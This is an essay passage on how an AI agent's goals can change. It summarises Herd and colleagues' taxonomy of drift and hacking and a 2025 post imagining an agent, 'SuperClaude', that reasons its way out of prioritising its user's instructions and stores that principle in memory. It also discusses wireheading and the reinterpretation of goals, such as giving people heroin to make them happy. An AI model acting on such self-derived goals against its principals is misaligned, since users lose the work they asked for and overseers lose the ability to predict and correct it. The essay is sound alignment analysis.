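The last guess is that a tight agent's reasoning does not change its goal, but it may change what the goal's words refer to without changing the words. *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, by Herd, Read and colleagues, describes four ways in which an agent's effective goals can change, and argues that protecting the agent from one can expose it to another. The table compares a design whose makers fix its goals in advance with one in which, as in people, things that predict a reward become rewarding themselves.

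| Kind of change | Example | Fixed goals | Goals learned by association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation drift | A person learns to like mushrooms | Prevented | Likely |
| Representation drift | Someone decides that cows are pets and deserve the same protection | Potentially catastrophic | Much less serious |
| Motivation hacking | An agent edits its own motivation so that it is always satisfied | Less likely | A risk |
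| Representation hacking | An agent that values rabbits simulates them instead of looking after real ones | Less likely if the goal rules out simulations | A risk |

Representation drift is the main danger for a tightly coupled agent. An AI with the fixed goal of making people happy might at first pursue it in ordinary ways and later conclude that heroin would work better, much as in the dopamine-drip scenario. Because the AI is tightly coupled, it would act on the new interpretation.

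People have some protection against this because their subgoals acquire a value of their own. A Christian who helps the poor in order to follow God's word may lose their faith and keep helping them. On a goal stack, removing the religious goal should also remove the charitable one above it. The loose connection keeps a person's behaviour stable while their beliefs change, but it also lets people become devoted to an activity like stamp collecting for its own sake.

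Motivation hacking depends on how an agent judges its options. Someone offered a device that would keep them in ecstasy for the rest of their life will refuse it if they judge it by their current goals, because they would stop pursuing those goals. They will accept if they judge it by how much reward they would receive. An agent could protect itself by predicting the consequences of each action and judging them by its current goals, but doing this for every thought might be far too slow. Herd and colleagues suggest a compromise in which quick, learned values guide thoughts and the slower check applies only to actions, so the agent's thoughts would be controlled more loosely than its actions.

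Seth Herd returned to the subject in 2025 with *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, which imagines a language model agent called SuperClaude. The agent is very nice and unusually good at long tasks, and it thinks a great deal while it works. Some of that thinking may be about its own goals. Its trained tendencies would then compete over long chains of reasoning, which could lead it to situations that its training never covered.

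A conclusion the AI reached this way would matter little if it disappeared at the end of the task, but *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* points out that even a limited memory could give it a lasting effect. For example, SuperClaude might decide that it has no good reason to put one user's instructions above everyone else's interests, and store that as a principle for later work. Herd thinks SuperClaude's conclusions would be very hard to predict.

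One reader objected that thinking about a goal isn't the same as being able to change it. A person can question whether they want to be thirsty and still be thirsty. Developers have trained models to follow instructions so thoroughly that this tendency might be just as hard to reason away. But hunger strikers are still hungry, even though a goal they adopted through reasoning controls what they do. If AI can do the same, a goal it adopted through reasoning could override a trained tendency without removing it.

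The comparison with hunger strikers shows that an AI could pursue a goal its training didn't favour, but not how likely this is. Most people who think about their goals don't starve themselves, and most who decide to change their lives soon return to their old habits. A goal reached by thinking about goals is still an explicit goal, and an agent can lapse from it as from any other. Loose coupling makes it easier for an agent to adopt a goal its training didn't favour, but harder to keep acting on it.

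*Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* makes a more optimistic case. Agents built on language models store their goals in readable text, so people can predict their behavior much as they predict one another's, from beliefs and desires. If SuperClaude wrote its new principle in its memory, its developers could find and delete it. But if the principle only put a trained tendency into words, SuperClaude might well write it down again.
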